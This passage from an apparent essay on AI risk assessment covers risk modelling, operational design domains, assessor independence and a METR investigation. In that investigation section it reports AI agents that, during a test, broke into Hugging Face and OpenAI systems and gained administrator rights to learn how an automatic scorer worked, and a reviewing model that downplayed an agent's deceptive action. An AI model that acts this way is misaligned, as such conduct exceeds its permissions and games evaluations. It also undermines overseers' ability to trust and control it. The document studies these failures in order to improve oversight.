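2. Break each scenario into a chain of events.
3. Estimate the harm without AI.
4. Choose test scores that indicate how capable a model is.
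5. Ask experts how much a model with those scores would change each link in the chain.
6. Combine the answers.

Experts give ranges, and a Monte Carlo simulation draws from them at random many times to produce a spread of possible losses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, recommends reducing bias in the experts' answers through methods such as training them to give well-calibrated probabilities and using diverse panels.

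*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett and colleagues, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by unskilled criminals to operations by states. It compared expected yearly losses from attackers using the best AI of the time with those from attackers using an AI that can solve the hardest tasks in two standard tests. AI increased the risk across the types of attack, in some scenarios by making attacks more likely to succeed and in others by allowing more people to attempt them.

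The estimates are fragile, however. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller firms. The project also used language models to stand in for experts, even though it was assessing the danger from language models. And one of its two tests, Cybench, was nearly saturated within months. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of it, so it could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one.

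Anterola and colleagues extended the approach to calculate a required level of protection, which OpenAI's threshold does not specify. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts in a year by the probability of success and the harm per success, with and without AI. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion to that cost. To keep the increase below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public.

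The calculation shows what a company would have to measure, but its results are much less reliable than they look. The team chose many of the inputs themselves, worked backwards from the $500 billion total to the figures for each type of attack, and had no source for how well different release conditions keep attackers out. They also assumed that AI doesn't help defenders. About $49.7 billion of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where AI probably helps defenders most. Even without those crimes, $18.25 billion of added harm would remain.

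The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law, where it refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. Their firmest conclusion, that public access exceeds the benchmark, is therefore about the total cost of crime and does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

Their proposed trigger for extra safeguards also has the same arithmetic problem as the gas detector. They would require stronger protection once a model's rate of completing the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, and they use a confidence interval to prevent a single lucky run from triggering that requirement. But the lower limit of the interval they chose rises above zero after one success, so a single run can still trigger it.

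If a model fails every attempt in a capability evaluation, that is weak evidence of safety. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. Anterola and colleagues list models that failed all ten attempts as having a success rate under 5%, but at 95% confidence the rate could be as high as 26%.

For biology, they produced no figure. They divided an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and found that existing tests concentrate on planning and on knowledge available in text. There are no agreed tests for preparing and spreading an agent, the stages with the gravest consequences. On this evidence, OpenAI could not complete the calculation for its High threshold if it tried.

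In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues agree with the safety engineers that capability evaluations do not measure risk, and with Koessler and colleagues that the alternative is immature. The EU's code of practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is.

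Two of the technical problems they describe matter especially for acceptance criteria. The first is that most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If two steps each succeed 10% of the time, both succeed 1% of the time when they are independent, but 10% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. The second is that a risk model includes only the scenarios that someone chose, so its total may be a lower bound on the real risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable.

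### The complaint that developers never state their odds

Researchers who fear AI far more than AI Now does have also asked developers for numbers. Collman, Rogero and Brewer do so in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The paper appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, though the views are their own. Collman and colleagues consider extinction-level disasters very likely and think developers hide how large the risk is, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risks speculative and think developers use them to justify lower standards.

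They reviewed five frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or set up a process for estimating probabilities. They think a proper framework would state the probability that the company fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, fails to detect it, or cannot guard against it. They also point out that a test result shows the least a model can do, since users may later get more out of it. To show how often companies overlook this, they rewrote some of the companies' sentences to include the missing uncertainty. For example, Google DeepMind wrote of models that pose risks of severe harm, and they changed this to models that "we assess to" pose such risks.

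Some details of the critique are out of date. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to continue developing a model that it still rated "high" risk after safeguards, but the current version has no such rule. Anthropic has since introduced Risk Reports, which address part of the complaint. Neither company's policy yet includes the numbers that Collman and colleagues want.

Collman and colleagues want a numerical estimate of risk even if it is a guess, and note that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. A safety engineer might object that NASA can base such estimates on tests of parts and on past flights, and that readers can mistake a precise-looking guess for a measurement. A numerical guess cannot prove that a system meets a risk limit, but it has uses that a phrase such as "meaningful assistance" does not. Outsiders can compare it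 with other companies' guesses, notice when it changes, and ask why a company that puts the chance of disaster at a few per cent is going ahead.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Part of the dispute is the factual question of whether anyone can estimate AI risk well enough to compare it with a limit. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that most concern developers have not happened. More common harms would allow a fairer test. Before a major release, one team could predict the change in ransomware losses among small firms from the AI model's test scores alone. A second team could predict the same change using a full risk model that included attackers, defences and the conditions of release. A year later, someone could compare both predictions with insurance claims.

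If the scores alone did as well as the full model, developers would have some evidence for their shortcut, at least for that harm. If the full model did clearly better, the engineers would have a strong case that hazard analysis adds something evaluations miss. If both did badly, that would support Koessler and colleagues' caution.

Even this test would be difficult. Jackson and colleagues report that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that incident records seldom show whether an attacker used AI. As attackers adopt AI, it also becomes harder to know what would have happened without it, so researchers may need controlled trials with recruited participants. Accurate predictions about ransomware would also be little evidence that predictions about pathogens are accurate. For harms without a historical record, workshop participants suggested weaker checks, such as whether a result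 stays stable when uncertain inputs change and whether different risk models rank the same safeguards in the same order. These checks can reveal flaws in a model, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

No experiment can determine how much risk is acceptable. A regulator would have to choose the limit, preferably before developers submit their estimates, so that nobody can fit the limit to the result. For biological attacks, no developer could currently show that its model met a numerical limit. AI Now would keep such a model out of safety-critical and defence work until its developer could show this. Under Koessler and colleagues' approach, an estimate above the limit could instead lead to further evaluations or a regulator's review, and the developer might still be allowed to go ahead.

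## Whether a model without a defined use can be assured

A regulator that set a numerical limit on risk would still have to specify which use the limit applied to. Engineers tie every safety claim to a use and a setting because the same claim can be true in one setting and false in another. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Bloomfield and Rushby note that requirements should mostly describe the changes a system is meant to make in its surroundings. Working out what engineers may assume about those surroundings is often the most error-prone part of the job. Nobody can write those assumptions down for a general-purpose model, because people may use it almost anywhere.

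### What an aircraft certificate covers

Khlaaf compares AI assessment with type certification, in which a regulator approves the design of a particular aircraft. There is no certificate for a generic vehicle. In the United States, a manufacturer first tells the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) what the aircraft is for. The agency then sets the "certification basis", the rules this design must meet, and adds special conditions for novel features, according to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026). The manufacturer plans how it will show compliance with each rule before the main inspections and flight tests.

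The FAA also approves an aircraft only for a kind of use. Under the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, it must find that nothing makes the aircraft unsafe "for the category in which certification is requested". A crop-spraying aircraft can get a restricted certificate if it is safe within the limits set for that work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate* makes those operating limitations part of the certificate.

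Aviation regulators can approve a component before anyone has chosen the aircraft for it. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates, and a general-purpose model is more like an engine than an aircraft. But the engine's maker has to describe how it operates and propose limits on its operation, and the certificate does not establish whether a given aircraft is safe with that engine. For flights far from any diversion airport, the FAA approves particular combinations of airplane and engine. On twin-engine aircraft, the target is generally no more than 0.02 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours if the nearest airport is up to three hours away, and 0.01 beyond that. An engine with a rate of 0.015 would be acceptable only on the first kind of route.

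The engine precedent would support approving a general-purpose model on its own if the model had stated limits and a known failure rate within them. Khlaaf's 2023 proposal offered a way to set those limits separately for each use.

### The operational design domain

For AI systems in general, Khlaaf's version of the operational design domain replaces the road types and weather of automated driving with five categories:

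- the application, such as health, law or critical infrastructure;
- the people involved, including users, people whose data trained the model, and anyone who supervises it;
- the "vector", or part of the system through which harm could come, from sensors and training data to the user interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability;
- assets, such as data, money and equipment.

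An assessor chooses one application and decides whether to examine the whole product or a part of it. The assessor then reviews every category, including those that look harmless, and asks what hazards could arise when they interact. A table lists each hazard with its source, trigger, effects and risk rating. Khlaaf's example is a program that classifies skin cancers. The source of the hazard is training images that do not properly represent some groups, the trigger is the program's use on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher chance of missing a cancer. Khlaaf rates this 2B, an unacceptable risk under the rules of the Codex analysis.

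The team then proposes mitigations, which become the system's safety requirements. For the skin cancer program, one requirement might be a minimum detection rate for each skin tone. The team rates each hazard again with the mitigations in place and repeats the process until no undesirable risk remains.

An auditor would use the domain to decide which evidence counts. Khlaaf, in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, told a US government agency in 2023 that audits should check specific claims, because a score on an accepted benchmark may be irrelevant to the claim. An auditor of the skin cancer program would ask whether the test images covered the patients in the declared domain, and how the program might come to be used on other patients. Khlaaf thought this process was too rigorous for applications that are not mission-critical.

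The method leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. The lowest-level entries in the published lists comprise 16 kinds of people, 17 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which gives about 36,000 combinations for a single application. Nobody will examine them all, so the categories work more like the guide words in a hazard and operability study. They are better at prompting questions than at drawing a boundary. A car can detect rain and hand over to its driver, but a program cannot check a limit such as "human health". *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) reports a similar gap in European aviation, where developers must define an operational design domain but have no further guidance on how to do it. The paper proposes a tabular format.

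The 2023 proposal did not rule out general-purpose models. Khlaaf called for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and thought it unproductive to insist on first evaluating a model for every conceivable task. The proposal leaves open whether such a model could pass an assessment for even one safety-related use.

### A trace for maintenance logs

Suppose an airline wants a general-purpose model to summarise its maintenance logs, so that planners can decide what to inspect each night. The main hazard is that a summary leaves out a serious open defect, such as repeated low hydraulic pressure, and the aircraft flies without an inspection.

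With 200 aircraft and one summary per aircraft each day, the airline produces 73,000 summaries a year. Suppose one log in 100, or 730 a year, contains a serious open defect, and routine checks catch nine in ten of the defects that the summaries miss. If the airline will tolerate one uninspected defect every ten years, or 0.1 a year, the model may omit the defect for at most 0.1 ÷ (730 × 0.1) of these logs, or one in 730. About 2,200 representative trials on such logs without an omission would give 95% confidence that the model meets this target.

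| Link | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|
| Use | English-language logs for one aircraft type, covering 30 days, read by trained planners |
| Hazard | The summary omits a serious open defect and the aircraft flies uninspected |
| Requirement | No more than one omission per 730 logs that contain such a defect |
| Design choice | The model works only from the log supplied; a conventional program checks that every open defect's number appears in the summary |
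| Test | 2,200 past logs with serious defects, including rare faults and unusual wording |
| Evidence | Results with no omissions, stored with the model version, the instructions and the logs used |

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a model confined to a given text has little opportunity to bring in material from its training, although it may still misread the text. The conventional program would catch a summary that omitted a defect number, but not one that included the number and described a recurring leak as repaired.

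For that error, the trace breaks between the requirement and the design. In ordinary software, an engineer could show a reviewer the code that decides whether a defect is still open. A model learned its behaviour from data, so it has no corresponding part to review. The break also weakens the links below it. The 2,200 trials are evidence about similar logs, but without knowing why the model succeeded, the airline cannot tell which differences between logs matter. A new mechanic's abbreviations might have no effect or might cause omissions. When the developer releases a new version, the airline cannot tell which old results still hold, so it has to rerun all the tests.

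Any machine-learning model has these problems, including one built only for maintenance logs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to restore traceability through the training data. In its 2024 guidance, EASA proposed "learning assurance", which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well on data not used in training. The developer defines the operational design domain, the conditions the system is built for, and then selects data to cover it. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary, EASA's draft of the next version treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot show which rule produced an output can at least show that the system was operating within that domain.

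This repair works much less well for a general-purpose model. The developer collected the training data before the airline had described how it would use the model, and the airline normally cannot inspect that data to see whether it covers hydraulic faults. A general-purpose model therefore lacks the link from the domain to the data, in addition to the broken link between requirement and design that it shares with a purpose-built model.

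EASA has not ruled out such models. Its 2024 guidance would initially keep machine learning out of aircraft components at the two highest assurance levels, and the draft, according to its summary, would cautiously allow off-the-shelf language models in less critical roles. None of this is binding yet. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to respond to comments on its first proposed AI rules.

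Whether the tool that writes the log summaries needs qualification (formal approval for its task) depends largely on whether anyone checks the summaries. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on unverified output in safety-related work, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Planners could verify the summaries by reading every log in full, but then the summaries would save them no time.

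### Dividing the argument between developer and deployer

A defender of general-purpose models can answer that no single company has to make the whole argument. The developer would cover the model, and the deployer, the company that puts it to use, would cover the application. The principle is sound, since aviation divides the work between engine and aircraft makers in much the same way. In practice, however, each company holds evidence that the other needs. The airline has the logs and knows what planners do with a summary, while the developer knows what went into the training data, how the model failed in tests, and what other customers have complained about.

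Developers publish some of this in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to take destructive actions, for example, should make an airline hesitate before letting that model edit maintenance records. But the developer has not tested how often the model omits defects from this airline's logs, so the system card cannot include that rate. The weapons and cyberattack evaluations required by frontier safety frameworks do not help estimate it either. The airline can measure the rate itself, but it cannot reconstruct the training data or find out about other customers' failures.

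Dividing the argument does not make the developer's part easy either. Bloomfield and Rushby reason that a general-purpose tool will face more demands than any single application, so it should be more highly assured, even though assuring it seems harder.

Some harms, such as help with weapons, hardly depend on the application. The developer can deal with these alone as long as it can soundly argue that the model lacks the ability to cause them. Once the model has that ability and safety depends on safeguards, the setting matters again. A few dozen identified planners who can submit only maintenance logs pose a much smaller problem than millions of anonymous users with an open text box.

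Usage policies and access tiers might also serve as a partial domain. A usage policy lists what customers may not do, and an access tier reserves some abilities for approved customers. EASA suggests that regulators ask what task a system supports, which decisions it may influence, where the boundaries of its domain lie and what it should not be used for. A usage policy covers only the last question. It also permits any use it does not forbid, tested or not, whereas an aircraft's operating limits confine it to conditions in which the manufacturer has shown it to be safe. Access tiers are closer to a real domain because a developer can enforce them technically, but they control who uses the model and usually not what those people rely on it for.

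A workable division would therefore require more than a published report from one side and a signed contract from the other.

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Use | State which tasks, languages and lengths of input it has tested, and which uses it does not support | Describe the users, the inputs and the decisions that depend on the output |
| Evidence | Supply error rates, known kinds of failure and an account of the training data | Analyse the hazards, test on its own data and add checks outside the model |
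| Changes | Keep fixed versions available and give notice before withdrawing one | Repeat the tests after any change to the model or its instructions |
| Failures | Collect reports from all customers and warn those affected | Monitor the system, report failures and be able to work without it |

Most of these duties have precedents in aviation. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that are "frozen" when the regulator approves them. The FAA requires holders of type certificates to report certain failures within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. The duty to retest is particularly important when a deployer trains the model further, which Bloomfield and Rushby note can accidentally weaken the developer's protections.

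It is less clear who would make the developer do its share. In 2023 Khlaaf argued that AI rules should largely follow those of each sector and opposed a general licensing scheme. This approach suits the deployer's duties, since an aviation regulator already supervises airlines. But that regulator may have no authority over a company that sells a language model to airlines, law firms and schools, and a single airline is unlikely to have the bargaining power to demand training records.

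If the developer refuses, the airline can still treat the model as an untrusted component and get its assurance from checks outside the model, which is the "safe use of AI" that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The airline could keep the program that looks for missing defect numbers and require planners to open the original entry before they postpone any inspection. If its own tests showed that these checks still missed too many defects, the planners would have to go back to reading the logs.

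## Whether developers can assess their own models

An airline that buys a general-purpose model has to rely partly on evidence the developer gathered about its own product. In other safety-critical industries, someone outside the project judges such evidence before the product enters service. One reason is that the designers have deadlines and a stake in the result. Another is that a team that overlooked a hazard when writing the requirements will probably overlook it again when checking them. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry group, the most serious faults tend to be in areas that nobody had addressed.

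### Independence in the standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, distinguishes audits from assessments. An auditor checks whether people followed the agreed procedures, while an assessor judges whether the system is safe enough and whether its requirements were complete. The 61508 Association stresses that one does not replace the other.

Assessors can have three grades of independence. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation is separate in its management and other resources. A draft of the standard by its publisher, the IEC (1997), shows how the grade rises with the danger:

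| Safety integrity level | Typical consequence of failure | Independent person | Independent department | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Minor injury | Recommended minimum | Optional | Optional |
| SIL 2 | One death, or serious permanent injuries | Minimum for familiar designs | Minimum for novel or complex designs | Optional |
| SIL 3 | Several deaths | Insufficient | Minimum for familiar designs | Minimum for novel or complex designs |
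| SIL 4 | Very many deaths | Insufficient | Insufficient | Recommended minimum |

The standard sets the grade by SIL while engineers design and build the safety system, and by consequence for most of the rest of the system's life, but the pattern is the same. A company that chooses a lower grade has to explain why. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a web page from the control-system maker Yokogawa, quotes the SIL table from the 2010 edition, which calls the grades the "minimum required" instead of "highly recommended".

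Besides being independent, assessors must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information, hardware and software. They must cover every phase of the system's life and finish an assessment before the hazards are present. The assessment should also cover any tools they use. At the end, they recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

These rules allow a company to use its own staff even for the highest grade, provided that they belong to a body with separate management and resources. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, which reproduces the IEC's guidance, makes the same point about third-party certification. Assessors only make recommendations, so managers can overrule them. But managers who do so risk prosecution if someone is hurt, because the law in most developed countries punishes owners who neglect their duty of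 care.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires independence for some of its objectives. At Level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, developers must meet 30 of the 71 objectives with independence. The figures are 18 of 69 at Level B, 5 of 62 at Level C and 2 of 26 at Level D. For most of these objectives, independence means only that someone other than the author checks the work. In quality assurance, the checker must also have the authority to get problems corrected.

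The reasons behind these numbers are not well documented. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the safety argument implicit in DO-178C. It reported that the committee behind the standard broadly agreed on the objectives but not on the reasons for them, and agreed even less about why each objective belonged at a particular level. The grades are therefore evidence of what experienced engineers consider prudent, but they do not measure how much safety each degree of separation adds.

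British defence goes further on who chooses the assessor. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the contractor appoints an auditor, independent of the areas under audit, to check that the contractor is following its safety plan. The ministry may also appoint an independent safety auditor, who can assess whether the plan itself is good enough. The contractor must give this auditor reasonable access to its safety records. If something prevents access, such as a foreign export control, the contractor must tell the ministry as early as possible, and the parties then try to resolve the problem, often with a confidentiality agreement. The ministry does not appoint an independent auditor for every project. Its policy, set out in *Independent Assurance* (2023), is that independent review should be proportionate to the risk.

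### Who decides at a frontier developer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each write their own capability thresholds, and their staff run most of the evaluations. Outside organisations contribute some tests, but the company's staff judge the results, and its executives then approve the release.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence about severe risks. It says it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives. It credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits.

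Assessors under IEC 61508 also only make recommendations, so an AI company's power to override its advisory group is not in itself a departure from the standard. The main difference is that a plant owner who started up after a rejection would have to justify that decision to a safety regulator, while the AI company may have to answer only to its board.

Governments can sometimes halt a frontier model by other means. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. But the order came after release, and an export-control directive is not a safety assessment that the developer must pass.

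For the index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas. Seven specialists in AI research and governance, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded each company from A to F in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

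| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The panel is independent of the companies, unlike their own safety staff, but it worked from documents. It could therefore notice that a company had published no trial of how much its model helps novices, but not find out whether a published trial had been run well. The evidence also stops before the Hugging Face break-in in July.

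The institute also has its own policy aims. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A company could be candid about its models and still lose marks for not endorsing the statement. The grades are useful for comparing what companies disclose and promise, but they provide little evidence of whether a particular model is safe.

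### METR's investigation of the break-in

Outside testers see more than the index panel does, on terms they negotiate with the developer. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR tested it for signs that it could contribute to a catastrophic loss of control. METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that automated review of the model's reasoning had helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Such a checklist gives testers information they could not otherwise get, but they still have to take the developer's word for some of it.

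The fullest public account of such terms comes from the investigation that followed the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose doubts about safety cases came up earlier, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out what they could and could not do:

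- **Scope.** The parties agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the records the team reviewed came from the last week.
- **Access.** OpenAI supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The team spoke to nine researchers in some depth. It could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but could not retrieve it directly, and it could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had locked that model away from its own researchers too.
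- **Payment.** METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.
- **Publication.** METR could always describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redaction was important to its conclusions.

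The investigation had no power over any release, and its scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how OpenAI planned to improve them. A safety assessor would normally start with those subjects.

The exclusion of events from 13 to 19 July affected even the questions within scope. During that period, agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure, and by the end of it they had administrator rights on the system that held their messages. OpenAI copied the messages for investigators on 20 July, so agents could have altered them first. METR thought this unlikely, but could not check because it had no transcripts from those days.

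Time was also short. Three people working for six days have at most 18 working days between them, or one for every 72 transcripts, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The team delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators acknowledged that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them. IEC 61508 addresses this sort of problem by including the assessors' tools in the assessment.

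Even so, the investigation gave the public information it probably would not otherwise have had. Early accounts said the agents broke in to steal the test's answers, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. After the team pointed out gaps in the first set of about 285 transcripts, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied far more. The team then traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

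Critics focused on who had set the limits. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited New York Times reporting that the company had dictated the terms of the audit, allowed data from only one week and limited other access. METR's account largely supports this, although the formal window was 18 days and the parties agreed on the questions. The senator's office also suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

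Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a METR report reposted on the forum LessWrong, objected to the word "independent". One argued that OpenAI could deny future access to investigators whose conclusions it disliked. This commenter wanted a neutral body with editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents. Others replied that a limited outside investigation was still much better than the company's account alone.

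The worry about future access is a more serious problem than the free computing time, which METR spent on the investigation itself. A lecture from the IET, the British engineering institution, defines an independent auditor as one who can give an opinion "without vulnerability to commercial, project or other pressure". METR wrote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but it is the kind of pressure the definition is meant to exclude.

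### Secrecy, expertise and missing standards

Khlaaf thinks trade secrets are a poor reason for developers to limit what outsiders see. In a comment that the AI Now Institute reproduces, Khlaaf pointed out that assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property, and said the same "can be done for A.I. providers".

The comparison is persuasive about confidentiality, but companies in those industries give access because they have to. An aircraft maker cannot sell an airliner without a certificate, and a defence contractor that refuses reasonable access may be in breach of contract. METR had no certificate to withhold or contract to enforce. The precedent is therefore a better argument for compulsory access than for expecting developers to volunteer it.

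Model weights are harder to share safely than ordinary trade secrets, because a thief who copies them has the working product, whereas a thief with an aircraft's drawings still needs a factory. But assessors rarely need to take the weights away, since they can query a model on the developer's premises, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have had good security reasons to shut down the model behind most of the attack, but the shutdown meant that nobody outside the company could rerun the test with different instructions.

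Expertise is scarce too, and much of it is inside the companies, which Bloomfield and Rushby gave as a reason to rely on internal scrutiny. The UK Ministry of Defence foresaw the same difficulty with new technology. Its standard still requires competence but lets contractors draw on skills from related fields and seek outside advice. For a frontier model, a mixed team might include security engineers, biologists, hazard analysts and machine-learning researchers, though it would still need more than six days.

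The lack of agreed audit standards is the largest of these difficulties. A functional safety assessor starts by comparing the evidence with the standard clause by clause. An auditor of a frontier developer can compare the evidence with the company's own framework and report whether the company ran the evaluations it promised. That would be a worthwhile audit in the sense of IEC 61508, but an assessment also requires judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and most frameworks contain no number to judge it against.

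Aviation shows that a standard need not settle everything in advance. Holloway and Graydon found that nobody could judge in the abstract whether some of DO-178C's arguments were adequate, because the answer depended on the details of a project. They thought this showed some wisdom in the FAA's practice of approving software only for specific products. Frontier auditors could likewise begin with one model and one kind of use, then develop the standard case by case.

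Defenders can also point out that third-party testing is growing. The index praises OpenAI's external testing, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes tests by outside organisations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. More testing improves the evidence, but if the developer alone decides whether the results are good enough, it is still assessing itself.

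Current proposals would move some of that judgement outside the companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or review those investigations and would ask how the behaviour arose in training, which the August terms excluded. The Future of Life Institute wants independent audits, thresholds that outsiders can measure and enforce, and a commitment from OpenAI to notify the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. METR's proposal would mostly help people learn from failures, while the institute's could also affect whether a release goes ahead.

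### The grade that present arrangements reach

The catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks address fall under "very many" deaths in the IEC table, which calls for assessment by an independent organisation. Even for "several" deaths, the novelty and complexity of a frontier model would be reasons for having an independent organisation assess it.

A developer's internal safety group could qualify as an independent department if its managers are separate from those who build the model. If its members work on the same teams as the builders, they are independent persons at best. Either way, the people who now judge the evidence before a release do not meet the recommended grade of independence unless the company can show that they have separate management and resources.

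METR is an independent organisation, but its August work met few of the other conditions for an assessment:

| IEC 61508 condition | METR's August 2026 investigation |
|---|---|
| Separate management and resources | Separate management and no fee; relied on OpenAI for computing time and for future access |
| Access to all relevant people, information and equipment | Nine researchers and a large set of transcripts; no access to the main model |
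| Coverage of every phase | Mostly one week; training, safeguards and remediation excluded |
| Assessment before hazards are present | Began after the break-in |
| Recommendation to accept or reject | Findings about one incident; no verdict on a model |

METR set out to explain an incident, not to approve a product, so it would be unfair to fault it for all of this. But no arrangement described here combines METR's separation from the developer with the access, timing and verdict of a full assessment.

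A developer could raise its grade without waiting for a new law. Because the IEC accepts an internal body with separate management and resources, a company could give its safety assessors their own budget and have them report directly to the board. Their pay and promotion should not depend on whether a model ships. An outside assessor would be more convincing, particularly if a regulator or major customer appointed the assessor, as the Ministry of Defence does. The contract would need to guarantee access to staff, records and the model, and the right to publish a conclusion the company dislikes.

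Assessments would also have to happen earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and the model that carried out most of the attack was never meant for release, so even a rigorous assessment just before release would have missed it. The IEC's rule would have required an assessment before the test began.

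## What failures of delegated self-certification show about voluntary frameworks

American aviation uses delegated certification, a middle course between self-assessment and outside assessment in which a regulator lets a manufacturer's staff make findings of compliance on the regulator's behalf. Bloomfield and Rushby offered this as a precedent for scrutiny inside AI companies, but acknowledged that the Boeing 737 MAX had exposed its dangers. Official investigations of the 737 MAX, and of a British military aircraft whose safety case an outside firm had signed off, show how assessment can fail even when procedures and signatures are in place.

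### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amended certificate. The rules required engineers to reassess the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected, but not the whole aircraft.

The FAA delegated much of this work to Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, who checked designs against federal rules while on Boeing's payroll. A small FAA office oversaw them and made some compliance findings itself. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reported that the office had delegated a high percentage of the approvals.

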